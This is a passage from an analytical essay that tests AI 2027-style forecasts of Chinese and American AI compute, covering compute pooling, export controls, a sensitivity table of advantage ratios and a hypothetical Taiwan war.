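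No one has reported a site like the scenario's either. Tianwan would have 40 percent of the national stock, or about 2 million H100e, by February 2027. Bayin Ulanqab, the largest Chinese site described earlier, has about 123,000. A site of several gigawatts would be very hard to hide, so one like Tianwan probably doesn't exist, though China could still be pooling the compute at existing sites.

Using the end-2026 estimates of 7 million H100e for OpenAI and 4.2 million for China, a Chinese project with two thirds of its country's compute would be at a 2.5 to 1 disadvantage, somewhat worse than the 1.5 or 2 to 1 in the follow-up. Without pooling, the disadvantage is about 11 to 1. The scenario's forecast of what Beijing would do with its chips was therefore much further off than its forecast of how many it would have.

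The American government has become more involved, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but in a different way. It has restricted who can use certain models and threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, but it hasn't merged any developers or moved their chips. There is still time for a government project by 2028. Berg and Ho's projection of 27 million H100e already looks low. If 72 percent of 52 million H100e is in the United States, the country has about 37 million H100e, a year ahead of their date. However, they based their projection on Nvidia's sales and left out Google's chips, and some of the 37 million are probably still awaiting installation.

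The first of Anthropic's two outcomes has become a little more likely since May. The Commerce Department's November limits on remote access were one of the steps the company wanted. But the government has also permitted some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which counts against that outcome.

### What the authors have changed

In July 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. It has since moved its dates earlier again, explaining in April 2026 that the length of coding tasks AI could handle was doubling about every four months, faster than it had assumed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shortened the timelines slightly more in August.

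The group has also lowered its compute forecast. In 2025 it projected that the world's AI data centers would reach 435 GW by 2030. *Europe 2031* follows the group's newer work in assuming slower growth, mostly because the machines that print the finest circuits on chips are in short supply. In the same work, China's share, measured in gigawatts, rises to about 15 percent by 2031.

A later takeoff would give China more time to make its own chips and pool its compute. The follow-up forecast that China would make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if American controls stayed weak, and by the late 2030s if Washington enforced them strictly. The group agreed that China would be in a strong position if the takeoff didn't come until the 2030s. But if OpenAI's compute keeps growing faster than China's total, each year of delay leaves China further from matching OpenAI, even if China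 pools all its compute.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's newest scenario, is a plan for avoiding the race. Governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. The plan spreads AI capability among many developers, whereas the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* put half the world's compute in one company. The group never recommended that ending, however. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the new plan a recommendation and not a prediction, so it is little evidence of whether they now expect Beijing or Washington to pool compute.

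### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the middle of the follow-up's range, with 17.5 percent of world compute for the American leader and 10 percent for the Chinese project. It then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | American advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 to 1 |
| Chinese chips do a fifth less useful work | 2.2 to 1 |
| China has 8% of world compute and pools two thirds of it | 3.3 to 1 |
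| Washington merges its companies and reaches 50% | 5 to 1 |
| China's largest project has only 15% of its country's compute | 7.8 to 1 |

The most important question is whether China pools its compute at all, followed by whether American projects merge. Both are political decisions, and the forecasts give far less evidence for them than for chip production. A useful forecast would give each decision a probability that depends on the other, since either government might pool compute mainly because the other had.

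The chance of an American merger also depends on how close the companies are. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind when the story starts, and their leaders accept a merger partly because they can no longer compete. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a variant written in early 2026, puts two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. That is closer to the present, when Anthropic may have nearly as much compute as OpenAI. Leaders who think they can win would probably ask for much more than token payments, and the government would have to choose a winner with less evidence about which company was best.

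A war over Taiwan could change the outcome more than anything in the table. In *AI 2027*, TSMC still makes over 80 percent of America's AI chips, and Chinese hawks propose moving against the island, but China doesn't do so in the parts of the story where the projects form. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, an alternative scenario written by a reader, has China invade in late 2026. TSMC's engineers destroy the company's factory, and both countries need more than four years to replace it. China then pools its remaining compute, while the American president limits how many chips OpenBrain can use so that some are left for other industries.

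The details are speculative, but a rough calculation shows why the omission matters. If deliveries from Taiwan had stopped at the end of 2026, OpenAI would have had 7 million H100e and China the 3.2 million inside its borders. If China then made another million a year from its own materials and pooled all its chips, it would match OpenAI in nearly four years. At recent growth rates, it would never catch up. OpenAI could stay ahead by renting chips from other American owners, unless a president limited its share, as in the reader's story.
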